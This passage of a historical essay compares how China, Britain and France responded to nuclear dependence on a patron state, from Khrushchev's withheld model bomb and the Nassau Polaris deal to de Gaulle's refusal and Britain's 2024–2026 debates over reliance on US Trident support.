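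The Geneva negotiations were only part of the reason Khrushchev withheld the model bomb. He had already decided that sending it would depend on how relations with China developed, and that if they did not improve, the later China mastered the technology the better. He later said that he could not go on supplying the bomb like "obedient slaves" while the Chinese were denouncing him, so he, like Mao, thought the arrangement humiliated him.

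Other military help continued, so Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the letter as a warning. The leadership in Beijing took it as final. Zhou told the ministers in charge that China would start from scratch on its own and should expect to need eight years. The bomb project later received the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter. In July and August 1960 Moscow recalled all its remaining nuclear specialists, and most took their blueprints with them. Only nine of the thirty nuclear industrial projects in the agreements were complete by September, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment.

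The recall slowed the Chinese programme but came too late to stop it. Thousands of Chinese scientists and technicians had by then worked with Soviet specialists, and China had uranium mines, a research reactor and a partly equipped enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Shen and Xia judge that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. They quote a Soviet embassy official, Aleksei Brezhnev, who called withholding the model bomb a blunder because it could no longer prevent a Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

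### The test-ban treaty and the Chinese bomb

In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal but were harder and more expensive. Because the three signatories already had proven designs, the ban would hinder them much less than a state preparing its first test. China had not joined the talks and refused to sign.

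On 15 August a Chinese government spokesman publicly accused Khrushchev of having refused China a sample bomb in June 1959. Beijing also objected that the treaty let the United States test underground and enlarge its stockpile. According to a press report in Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper archive, the Soviet government replied that the treaty changed nothing in that respect and left the Soviet Union free to do the same. This did not address China's position, since it had no bombs.

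Zhou circulated a proposal for all heads of state to meet and agree on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* treats this largely as propaganda against Moscow. Beijing risked nothing by proposing it, since none of the three signatories was going to agree.

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The government announced the same day that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and repeated its call for a summit to abolish them. The device used enriched uranium from the Lanzhou plant, whose Soviet installers had left in July 1960. The test came before the NPT's 1967 cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. It also alarmed India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962.

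### Pride and caution

The simplest explanation for China's conduct is that it was guarding its sovereignty after past violations. Foreign powers had held Chinese ports and territory within living memory, and Mao would not let another one own part of China's coast. This explanation fits the records of 1958 very well. A government that cared only about military strength would have taken the Soviet money for the station and spent its own on something else. It would also have had little use for a written right to enter Vladivostok that it did not expect to use. Historians have found the same concern in Mao's speeches to party audiences in 1956 and 1957, in which he repeatedly brought up the "unequal" relationship of Stalin's time.

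But the insult of 1958 cannot explain why China sought the bomb, because Mao had decided to build it more than three years earlier, when relations were at their warmest and Khrushchev had just agreed to return Port Arthur and close the joint companies. Status may still have mattered. In June 1958, a month before the quarrel over the fleet, Mao told senior officers that some people thought a country without the bomb counted for nothing, and that China would therefore make some. But he said this after the decision, to an audience that wanted such weapons.

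The other explanation is that Mao was hedging against a patron who might not come to his aid, or might stop supplying him. At the meeting in January 1955 he was already allowing for a bomb without Soviet help. In October 1956 Nie told his missile staff to negotiate with Moscow and prepare to work alone at the same time. By his own account to Yudin, Mao told Khrushchev in Moscow that Soviet refusals were useful because they forced China to work harder, and that getting everything from the Soviet Union would put China at a disadvantage. In both 1954 and 1959, Khrushchev offered nuclear protection as a reason for China to do without a bomb, or to wait for one, and each time Mao pursued one anyway. The guarantee probably failed because Khrushchev could not have made it firm enough. By 1959 he had shown that he would withhold promised help for the sake of a treaty with Washington.

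In 1958 Mao accused Moscow of thinking that a few atomic bombs put it in a position to control China. His complaint was about dependence, not fear of an attack. He worried about a Soviet nuclear strike later, after Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). Those later events made the hedge look wiser in hindsight.

Caution is therefore a better explanation than pride for China's bomb, but pride explains why Mao refused joint ownership of a fleet. The two motives supported each other, because Moscow could neither command nor take away a fleet that China owned. Mao did not demand equality in everything. He accepted Soviet teachers, old missiles and a second-rate bomb design. After 1964 he kept a small arsenal, partly because China was poor, and compared an arms race with the superpowers to "a beggar competing with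 a king over treasures". But he also tolerated being far weaker than his patron as long as China controlled what it had.

There is little evidence that China would have given up the bomb if the others had done so too. Beijing publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, but the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes that support as given in return for nuclear help while China pursued its own weapons. In private, China did not reply when Moscow asked it in 1958 to back a ban on testing and producing nuclear weapons. When Moscow asked in 1959 for its views on the spread of nuclear weapons, China answered that it expected the Soviet Union to deliver the equipment for the "final products".

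China stayed outside the NPT for more than twenty years and denounced it as discriminatory. It joined in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal, although the treaty still contained the unequal classes China had objected to.

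## Britain's acceptance of dependence at Nassau and after, 1957 to 2026

Britain regained American nuclear help in 1958, two years before China lost Soviet help and went on to finish its bomb alone. Britain then accepted a dependence on the United States that it had refused in 1949, when the Chiefs of Staff turned down American-made bombs. In 1962 Harold Macmillan, the Conservative prime minister, asked President Kennedy for American missiles, and British submarines have carried them since 1968.

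### The 1958 agreement

Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower then promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to relax the McMahon Act, the 1946 law that barred the United States from sharing weapon designs with Britain. In 1958 Congress amended the act to allow sharing only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and only Britain met that condition. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

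Britain therefore got American help because it had shown that it could manage without that help. British officials still describe the agreement this way. In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords, the Ministry of Defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid called it "premised upon the UK's status as an independent nuclear power" and said that the United States has no comparable agreement with any other country.

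The agreement covers information about weapons, submarine reactors, nuclear material and the non-nuclear parts of warheads. It does not allow either country to give the other a complete weapon. Britain used it to buy an American reactor for its first nuclear-powered submarine and to make its own version of an American warhead for its bombers.

### Blue Streak and Skybolt

By then Britain's main difficulty was getting a warhead to its target. It relied on the V-bombers, a fleet of jet aircraft, and Soviet air defences were improving. Their planned successor was Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile. Crews would have had to load it with liquid oxygen shortly before launch, so a Soviet strike could have destroyed it first at its fixed sites. Its cost also kept rising, and Macmillan's government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960.

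He could do so because Eisenhower had just offered him Skybolt, an air-launched ballistic missile that the Americans were developing. A V-bomber could have fired it from far outside Soviet defences. At about the same time, Britain let the US Navy base missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland.

Skybolt then failed its early flight tests and ran late and over budget. By December 1962 Kennedy had decided to drop it. The Americans had other missiles, so cancelling it saved them money, but Britain had scrapped its own missile and had nothing to replace its bombers with. As in 1946, Washington cut Britain off for reasons that had little to do with Britain. Many in London suspected otherwise, because Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had publicly attacked small independent nuclear forces that summer.

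### The terms agreed at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December 1962. The *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (American Presidency Project) records three offers. Kennedy first proposed finishing Skybolt as a joint project, with each country paying half of the remaining development cost. Macmillan declined, citing doubts about whether it would work, when it would be ready and what it would cost. Kennedy then suggested the Hound Dog cruise missile, which Macmillan turned down because of "technical difficulties". Finally, they turned to Polaris, a missile that American submarines already carried.

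The United States agreed to supply Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and provide the warheads. Britain would assign this force to NATO, which would choose its targets, and the United States would contribute a force at least as large. Both governments promised their "best endeavors" to develop a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which was never created.

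Macmillan secured one exception. Britain would use these forces to defend the alliance in all circumstances, "except where H.M.G. may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". The British government (H.M.G.) needs nobody's agreement to invoke the exception, and the statement does not define a supreme interest. The NPT's withdrawal clause, written a few years later, leaves a similar judgement to each state.

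The exception mattered more to Macmillan than the assignment to NATO. In any war the alliance fought together, Britain would probably have wanted to use its weapons alongside the Americans anyway. A separate British force was useful mainly if the Americans held back, and the exception covered that case.

### The price of Polaris

The two governments turned the Nassau statement into a contract on 6 April 1963. Under Article XI of the UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), Britain paid the same contract price as the US Navy for missiles from their joint production run, plus a share of overheads and a surcharge of 5 per cent. If C is the contract price and H the charge for overheads, government work and facilities, the price to Britain was:

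1.05 × C + H

The surcharge was Britain's contribution to American research and development after 1 January 1963, so Britain paid nothing towards the years of work before that date. The amount depended on how many missiles Britain bought, not on the cost of the development programme. At Nassau, Kennedy had asked Britain for half of the remaining bill for a missile that might not work. Four months later, Britain was instead paying a 5 per cent surcharge on a working missile.

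Britain also had to pay in dollars, through a trust fund that it topped up each quarter before the bills fell due, and to pay in full for any work to meet special British requirements. But its missiles came off the same production lines as American ones and had to meet the same standards, and each country promised to share later improvements with the other. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had supplied China with a missile that the Soviet army had retired.

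The contract also kept Britain dependent. It gave Britain the documents to make parts only as needed to maintain, repair and modify the equipment, not a general licence to build the missile. China's February 1959 purchase from Moscow, by contrast, had included the right to manufacture what it bought. Britain also needed American consent to give any third country the missiles or information about them. None of the sixteen articles sets an end date or a procedure for ending the sale.

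### Trident and the effect of a cut-off

In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government chose the American Trident missile to replace Polaris, and the two governments extended the 1963 agreement to cover it. Trident submarines began patrols in 1994. Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, so all its nuclear weapons now depend on one American missile.

Britain still builds and crews its own submarines, makes its own warheads, and keeps one submarine at sea at all times. Only the prime minister can order a launch. According to the UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence*, a launch does not require American permission, and a crew can fire without any outside control or input. An American president therefore probably could not block a launch from Washington.

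Britain depends on the United States to keep its nuclear weapons in working order. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that the missiles go back to the United States every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Britain also buys aeroshells, the casings it needs to produce warheads, from the United States. According to Forces News' *Nato faces risk of nuclear gap if US support wanes*, a paper by Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, adds warhead components, test data and satellite communications to the list.

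A cut-off would therefore take time to have its full effect. A submarine already on patrol could still fire. If the Americans stopped only the maintenance, the missiles would presumably become unreliable over the few years between services. If they withdrew all help, the force would fail sooner, but estimates of how much sooner are rough. The Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry set up by the think tank BASIC, concluded in 2014 that the British force depends on American acquiescence. BASIC's *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* cites the journalist Richard Norton-Taylor's view that without American help the force would last "months at best". That seems too short if Britain lost only scheduled maintenance, but more plausible if parts, data and technical support all stopped at once.

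The longest deadline is for new missiles. Ed Davey, leader of the opposition Liberal Democrats, says Britain's present missiles will need replacing in 2042. Britain has never built a submarine-launched ballistic missile, so it would have to start many years earlier to have its own ready by then.

### The 2024 renewal

The parts of the Mutual Defence Agreement that let the United States transfer nuclear material and equipment used to expire unless the two governments renewed them, most recently every ten years. On 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment that removed the end date (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024). In its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that the agreement had let Britain "significantly reduce costs" while keeping a deterrent it could operate independently.

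The renewal made supply more secure on paper. Chatham House notes that the agreement has clauses that make it difficult to terminate, but that an American government could ignore it, or threaten to, as leverage. Britain would have little legal recourse, because under the amended text the two governments settle disagreements by consulting each other and cannot take them to any outside body. Britain similarly could not enforce the Quebec Agreement in 1946, but the current promise is a public treaty, and American senators from both parties supported its extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

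The amendment also ended Parliament's regular chance to review the transfers. Pitt-Rashid first told the Lords committee that many of the changes were "housekeeping", but he agreed to stop using the word after several questions from Lord Boateng. In the Commons, 27 MPs signed a motion objecting that permanent cooperation on nuclear weapons breaches the NPT. The government answers that the NPT bans the transfer of weapons, which the agreement also forbids. The government has the better case on the wording of Article I. But the motion also cites Article VI, the disarmament clause, which is harder to reconcile with an open-ended arrangement for maintaining nuclear weapons.

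### British doubts about American reliability, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 made American leverage over Britain a practical worry. In July 2025 Britain and France issued the Northwood Declaration, under which their nuclear forces stay independent but can coordinate. Ministers insist that only the prime minister will control British weapons, as the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports.

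The argument sharpened in early 2026, when Trump was demanding Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and criticising Britain for staying out of the American and Israeli war against Iran. In March Davey called for Britain to service its existing missiles at home and then build its own replacements. He argues in the Liberal Democrats' *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that* that Britain will otherwise have to accept whatever terms a future president offers. His claim that the Royal Air Force for decades had a nuclear capability that "owed nothing to Washington" is exaggerated, because some of its bombs used the American warhead design that Britain had copied after 1958. The physicist Norman Dombey reports in *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience* that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, replied in the Commons that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it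 would work.

Later that month the cross-party Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recommended that Britain plan to move away from a relationship "so dependent" on the United States for nuclear and intelligence operations and conventional defence. The government's reply, published in June, quotes Starmer's preference for "interdependence and not overdependence". It points to closer nuclear cooperation with France, repeats that the United States is Britain's most important ally, and does not commit the government to a British missile.

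A British-built missile would be very expensive, and a French one would make Britain dependent on France instead of the United States. In August 2026, Hoyer's *Funding Trident won't solve Germany's nuclear dilemma* discussed reports that Germany wanted to help pay for the British force. German money could ease the strain on the British budget, but the missiles would still be American.

### What Britain gained and what it paid

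Britain clearly saved money, though nobody has published a reliable total. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the 1958 agreement had saved "a lot of money over the decades" but could not give a figure, because the saving consists of work that Britain never had to do. He also accepted that, on balance, the United States subsidises the British programme. As an official defending the agreement, he had much less reason to admit to a subsidy than to praise the agreement. The Polaris price formula also suggests that Britain saved money.

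Britain also got a better weapon than it could have built in the same time. Submarines are far harder to find and destroy than bombers on an airfield or Blue Streak missiles at fixed sites.

The effect of this dependence on British policy is harder to measure. The clearest test came in the 1960s, when Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam despite American pressure, and the Polaris programme continued. Britain also stayed out of Trump's war on Iran at first, though it later helped to defend Gulf states against Iranian strikes. These cases suggest that relying on American missiles has not obliged Britain to follow Washington into wars. Dependence may still have influenced policy without leaving a record, because a government that avoids a quarrel to protect its missile supply has no reason to write down that motive.

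The most visible diplomatic setback came within weeks, on 14 January 1963, when the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed Britain's entry to the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. The Nassau communiqué had recorded Kennedy's hope that the entry talks would soon succeed, but Britain did not join until 1973. CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962) notes that the purchase of Polaris clashed with French hopes for an independent European deterrent. Polaris gave de Gaulle a strong public argument, but he had made his doubts about British membership plain to Macmillan a few days before Nassau and might well have refused anyway.

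### Whether Britain was junior

In 2024, Lord Marland asked how Britain could avoid being the junior partner, and Lord Howell worried that it would look like a "subordinate or satrap" of the United States. Under the definition used here, Britain is junior, because it depends on the United States for missiles that the Americans can build, modify and sell without British consent.

But Britain did not accept the kind of inferiority that other states refused. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the Nassau terms did not require the weaker side to surrender mines or plants. The Polaris submarines were wholly British, with British crews, unlike the joint fleet that Mao rejected. The NPT later confirmed Britain's rank as a nuclear-weapon state. Nassau was much more like the aid that China kept accepting after the quarrel over the fleet than like the terms that Mao refused.

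Critics of the arrangement think this picture overstates Britain's independence. The Foreign Policy Centre's *The Future of Britain's WMD*, written when Britain was considering what should follow Trident, treats the idea of an independent British nuclear weapon as a "false premise". The critics and the government mostly mean different things by independence. A prime minister can apparently fire without permission, as the government claims, but Britain cannot keep a working force for long without American help, as the critics argue.

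Britain could tolerate this dependence because the United States was an ally that had promised to defend it, and a betrayal would not have left it defenceless overnight. Britain had also built its own bomb before it accepted American missiles, which gave it a fallback and a claim to be treated as a partner. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was offered its bargain in 1946 by its main rival.

That fallback has weakened. Britain had its own missile programme until it cancelled it in 1960. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that Britain is now rebuilding nuclear skills and facilities that it neglected in the 1990s and 2000s. Davey, who wants Britain to make its own missiles, expects the work to take two decades and cost billions of pounds.

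## France's refusal of Polaris and of the treaty, 1958 to 1992

At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy decided to offer Polaris missiles to France as well as Britain. French president Charles de Gaulle publicly turned them down less than four weeks later. France and Britain faced the same Soviet threat and relied on the same American promise of defence, so their opposite answers are unusually useful for understanding why a state refuses.

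### A seat beside Britain and America

France's bomb programme began before de Gaulle's presidency. *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026), a French general's account, traces the wish for a bomb to the collapse of 1940, when France's alliances failed to save it, and to the Americans' exclusion of France from the wartime bomb project. Pierre Mendès-France's government launched a weapons programme in 1954. Two years later, Soviet and American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt at Suez. Britain responded by moving closer to Washington, while France became more determined to have its own weapons. In April 1958, weeks before de Gaulle returned to power, the government set 1960 as the date for a first test, and he kept to it.

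On 17 September 1958 de Gaulle sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum on reforming NATO. He wanted France, Britain and the United States to form an organisation that would decide jointly on world problems. According to *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967), these decisions would include the use of nuclear weapons. The following year, *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* described de Gaulle's demands as nuclear cooperation with a French role in decisions on using the weapons, a common policy for regions such as Africa, and regular three-power consultation. Dillon told Eisenhower that Washington was "unwilling or unable" to meet them fully.

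*Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Dulles, 1959) records de Gaulle's resentment that NATO put France in effect under American control while American forces stayed entirely independent. This is a fair description of junior status. De Gaulle wanted France to join the senior group, but he was not seeking equality among all the allies, since West Germany and Italy would have had no seat in his organisation. He also had a security motive, because a French share in decisions on American weapons would have made the American guarantee less uncertain.

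France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. According to Vigilant, France then asked Washington for a real share of information on nuclear planning, at least a joint decision on using the American weapons stationed in France, and the kind of technical help Britain received. Kennedy refused when he met de Gaulle in 1961 because he wanted to keep exclusive control of American weapons and feared that nuclear weapons would spread. The Press' *Atom Sub for France* (1962) reported that Washington planned to sell France a nuclear-powered attack submarine that Eisenhower's administration had promised four years earlier, but France never received one.

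### What Kennedy meant by an opening

Kennedy explained his Polaris offer to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, over lunch on his yacht at Palm Beach on 29 December 1962. Alphand reported in a secret telegram to the French foreign minister that Kennedy called the Nassau proposal an "opening", a framework he hoped France would discuss before making a final decision (*Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, 1962).

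Kennedy offered France generous terms on control of its Polaris missiles. France could decide alone to fire them if its paramount interests were at stake. The submarines would have all-French crews, who would obey only French orders and would not need foreign radio systems. In an example based on Suez, he said that if France acted alone somewhere and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, France could threaten Moscow or Kiev in return. France could also go on building its own weapons, though Kennedy doubted that it could afford both programmes.

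He was vaguer about how to turn the missiles into a working force. TIME's *France*, a January 1963 report, put the weight of a French warhead at 1,543 pounds, about twice what Polaris could carry, so France would need American help to make its warheads smaller. It would also need help designing the submarines. Administration officials said the French terms were "similar" to Britain's but could not be "identical" without drastic changes in American law. Alphand thought Washington might change its mind about helping with warheads, but he had no promise of this.

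French diplomats had already begun to examine the offer as a practical purchase. According to CVCE's *Note de la délégation permanente de la France auprès de l'OTAN* (1962), the French delegation to NATO saw advantages in getting an effective missile and learning American techniques. It saw dependence on the United States for deliveries as a drawback, and it was especially worried that the missiles would normally belong to a NATO pool. It asked who would choose the targets and order a launch, whether France could decide alone to withdraw its submarines at once and without discussion, and whether American warhead technology came with the missiles. These concerns do not read like a refusal on principle, although the delegation assumed from the start that France, unlike Britain, would not treat Polaris as a substitute for a national force.

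In early January Macmillan's government also authorized its ambassador in Paris, Sir Pierson Dixon, to offer France nuclear cooperation, including Polaris technology, if the talks on British entry to the Common Market succeeded. Dixon replied that de Gaulle "would swallow any bait we offer him without taking the hook" (Macintyre 1994, *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto*).

### The multilateral force

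The Americans had first proposed a NATO nuclear force in December 1960. By the time of Nassau, the idea covered both the Nassau arrangement for national submarines assigned to NATO, which France could now join, and a fleet that the allies would own and operate together. TIME's *Europe* describes the later version of this fleet as 25 surface ships armed with Polaris missiles, each with a crew drawn from several NATO countries. The United States would keep final control over firing.

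Washington wanted the shared fleet mainly because of West Germany. Kennedy told Alphand that some European states, Germany above all, needed the impression that they had a nuclear capability, with "a European finger on the trigger". He admitted that he did not know who would command the force or decide to use it. Steininger's *Großbritannien und de Gaulle* quotes a British official who wrote in January 1963 that Germany would get no Polaris missiles of its own because London and Washington both wanted to keep it from getting anything close to a national deterrent.

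The plan de Gaulle refused would have given France a higher status than Germany, closer to Britain's. According to the French delegation's note, the American official William Tyler explained that only the British and French would have national crews and their own warheads. The other allies would serve in mixed crews, with the warheads under American control.

The French also doubted that the fleet would satisfy the Germans. In May 1963 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told Kennedy that it would "whet the German appetite" for a larger nuclear role. Kennedy answered that France's own bomb was a far greater incentive. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963), Couve conceded that France might be setting a bad example, but asked where Germany could find uranium or a test site. Kennedy pointed out that Israel had obtained uranium. At the end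 of 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join, and the fleet was never created.

### De Gaulle's reasons

De Gaulle rejected the Polaris offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963. *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963), a radio report with recorded extracts, includes his practical argument that France had neither submarines to launch Polaris nor thermonuclear warheads to put on it. By the time it had both, years later, Polaris might be worth little, and France would probably have its own missiles. He was right about the timing, since France's first missile submarine went on patrol in 1972 with French missiles, when the US Navy was already replacing Polaris. The Americans could have met this objection by supplying the missing technology, but De Gaulle did not say that he would accept Polaris if they did.

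He also argued that France would lose control of its weapons if it joined a multilateral force. Even if France kept the right to take them back, he said, it could hardly do so in the first moments of a nuclear war, when they would be tied into a shared system of command and communications. Kennedy's assurances about French crews and independent radio had answered part of this objection, but they did not settle how quickly a government could pull its submarines out of NATO's plans, an uncertainty Macmillan had accepted.

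De Gaulle's deeper objection was that the American guarantee had become uncertain. Now that Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, he said, nobody in the world, and particularly nobody in America, could say whether, when or how far American nuclear weapons would defend Europe. He still praised Kennedy's resolve in the Cuban missile crisis a few months earlier and called American weapons the essential guarantee of world peace, but he thought they would not necessarily answer every danger to France.

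Kennedy had told Alphand that defending Western Europe was a vital American interest and always would be, but his strategy made this harder to believe. From 1961 his administration wanted NATO to fight with conventional forces first and pause before using nuclear weapons. Bohlen wrote in December 1963, in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk*, that this "pause" had done more than anything else to help de Gaulle argue that Europe could not rely on America.

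French leaders make no firmer promise to their own allies. In March 2026 President Macron offered European countries a part in French nuclear exercises and possible temporary deployments of French nuclear forces on their soil. Vigilant reports that eight governments, including Germany and Poland, have agreed to begin talks. Under Macron's offer, France alone would decide whether to fire, and he would not share the planning or say exactly which interests France would defend.

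De Gaulle returned to the subject of rank throughout the press conference. He said it was a categorical imperative for "a great people" to be free to decide for itself and to have the means to protect that freedom. On Europe, he warned that a larger Common Market would turn into an Atlantic community "under American dependence and direction". Couve spoke in similar terms in private, telling Kennedy that France had a strong case for having nuclear weapons "just as the British had them". He also said that the French accepted or rejected a proposal on principle, while the British decided on convenience and then adjusted the facts to fit their principles.

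### A second offer

Kennedy tried again in the summer of 1963, just before the test-ban treaty was signed, when France still needed tests. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that Kennedy now recognised France as a nuclear power under the amended McMahon Act, a status only Britain had held until then. But he still linked help to cooperation within NATO, and he understood that de Gaulle had found the earlier proposal unsatisfactory because it placed Polaris under NATO.

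Kennedy's advisers doubted that another offer would achieve anything. Ball (1963), in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, argued that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that unconditional help would damage American interests in Europe. In December, Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, said that de Gaulle might accept items that saved France money, but that no conceivable American offer on atomic matters would change his policy. Bohlen expressly did not consider what an early offer might have done. This is an important gap, because de Gaulle had asked for help for years before anyone offered him Polaris. France did not sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

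### Leaving NATO's command

French nuclear bombers went on permanent alert on 1 October 1964. In March 1966 de Gaulle told Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, which placed allied forces under joint headquarters with an American supreme commander. He asked the allies to remove their troops and bases from France. In 1963 Bohlen had counted about 180 American installations and 35,000 troops there, and had seen no sign of a concerted French effort to remove them.

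The French government's main complaint was inequality. In Fordham University's *France's View of the Atlantic Alliance and NATO, 1966* (1966), it argued that integration put the allies in different situations, because France had to host two of the main headquarters, whose staff and installations had what amounted to extraterritorial status. Vigilant adds that de Gaulle feared being drawn into other countries' wars and disliked the American plan for a gradual response, which could mean a limited nuclear war on European soil.

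France stayed in the Atlantic alliance, so it kept the treaty promise of defence while escaping the arrangements that made it feel subordinate. Geography helped, because Soviet armies would have had to fight American troops in West Germany before they reached the French border. Few weaker states can refuse a patron's terms and keep so much of its protection. Dean Acheson predicted in a January 1963 memo to Kennedy, reproduced in Coleman's *Dean Acheson on French President Charles de Gaulle's Double Non*, that de Gaulle would push American influence out of Europe while counting on the NATO treaty and American nuclear power to fall back on.

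### Outside the treaty until 1992

France abstained when the UN General Assembly approved the NPT in June 1968, and it did not sign. Its delegate said that France would nevertheless behave exactly like the states that joined. French officials objected that the treaty did nothing to disarm the nuclear powers and so confirmed their privileges.

France's refusal of the treaty differs from China's rejection of a Soviet share in its navy and the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan because the treaty offered France a senior place, as a nuclear-weapon state. Signing would have barely reduced its military power, so security is a poor explanation for staying out. De Gaulle wanted to avoid endorsing a system that Washington and Moscow had designed together, and France's promise to behave as a member let him do that without encouraging a German bomb.

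French governments broadly kept the promise, though they were slow to restrain their exports. In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The contracts included safeguards, so the treaty would not have forbidden the sales, but the plants would have brought both buyers much closer to a bomb. France dropped both deals, partly under American pressure.

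President Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the treaty, and it did so in August 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty still had the same two classes of members as in 1968, and France gave up no weapons. The Cold War was over, and inspectors had just found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, so the French government cared more about preventing the spread of the bomb than about keeping its distance from a treaty it already followed. France resumed underground tests in 1995 and ended them permanently in 1996.

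### Denial, then secret help

Independence was expensive for France, which built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte to make weapons uranium and developed its own bombers, submarines and missiles. In the later 1960s, while Britain was buying finished missiles, the nuclear force took roughly half of all French spending on military equipment. French submarines began patrols nearly four years after Britain's first Polaris boat did.

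American policy added to the cost. In 1964 the Johnson administration barred exports that would help France build strategic missiles, and it later held up the sale of powerful computers that French weapons designers wanted. The first French force was still less independent than de Gaulle made it sound. Its Mirage IV bombers needed refuelling in the air to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union, and France had bought the tankers from the American company Boeing.

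President Nixon secretly reversed the policy of denial. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed this in 1989 in "The Covert French Connection", an article in *Foreign Policy*. American law made it difficult to hand over warhead designs, so French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a method officials called "negative guidance". The Americans also helped with missiles. In return, according to Ullman, France quietly coordinated its war plans with NATO's. He relied heavily on interviews with unnamed officials, but American documents declassified since then confirm that the programme existed and began under Nixon.

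Ullman's account shows that France did not object to American help in itself. By the time the help became substantial, in the 1970s, French bombers and submarines were already on duty, so a cut-off would have slowed their improvement but not disarmed France. The arrangement was also secret, so it did not make France look like a client. In 1974 the NATO allies publicly acknowledged that the British and French forces both strengthened the alliance's deterrence. France received the same recognition as Britain, which had assigned its weapons to NATO, even though France had refused to do so.

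### Rank or doubt about the guarantee

Doubt about American protection explains much of why France wanted a bomb, but not why it refused Polaris, because a missile that France could fire on its own authority would have addressed that doubt. Macmillan had insisted on Britain's right to act alone for this reason. The same doubt did not lead West Germany to build a bomb, though it was far more exposed to a Soviet attack than France.

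Britain and France responded differently partly for practical reasons. Britain already had compact warheads and an American submarine reactor, so it had a working Polaris force within six years. France would have had to wait for its own submarines or ask for much more help, which Kennedy had not promised. Britain also urgently needed a replacement for Skybolt, while France had a bomber almost ready. Even a French government that did not care about rank might reasonably have declined Polaris in January 1963, or at least bargained for the warheads first.

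De Gaulle chose not to bargain, although his diplomats had prepared questions and Kennedy had asked for talks. He publicly closed the subject at the same press conference where he blocked British entry to the Common Market. Bohlen thought de Gaulle saw any close relationship between a small country and the United States as a threat to the smaller country's sovereignty. If so, better terms would have made the offer more dangerous to him, because they would have tied France more tightly to Washington. His withdrawal from NATO's command and his refusal to sign the NPT fit the same view, since neither gave France any weapon it lacked.

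Between 1958 and 1961, de Gaulle sought a partnership like Britain's, with joint control and technical help, and Washington turned him down. His later refusal is therefore hard to blame on pride alone. A generous offer in 1958, before France had tested a bomb, might have led to a French equivalent of the Nassau agreement. By 1963 the offer came with an assignment to NATO and followed a bargain Kennedy had already struck with Britain. De Gaulle's successors were less hostile to Washington and took its help, but according to his former defence minister Pierre Messmer, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, they all continued his defence policy.

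## The states that accepted junior status in the treaty, 1965 to 1977

France stayed outside the NPT. West Germany, Italy and Japan had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb, but after years of bargaining they joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. A once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department released in 2018, follows much of this bargaining telegram by telegram. It gives the American side, so its judgements of allied motives need some caution.

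### How two drafts became one

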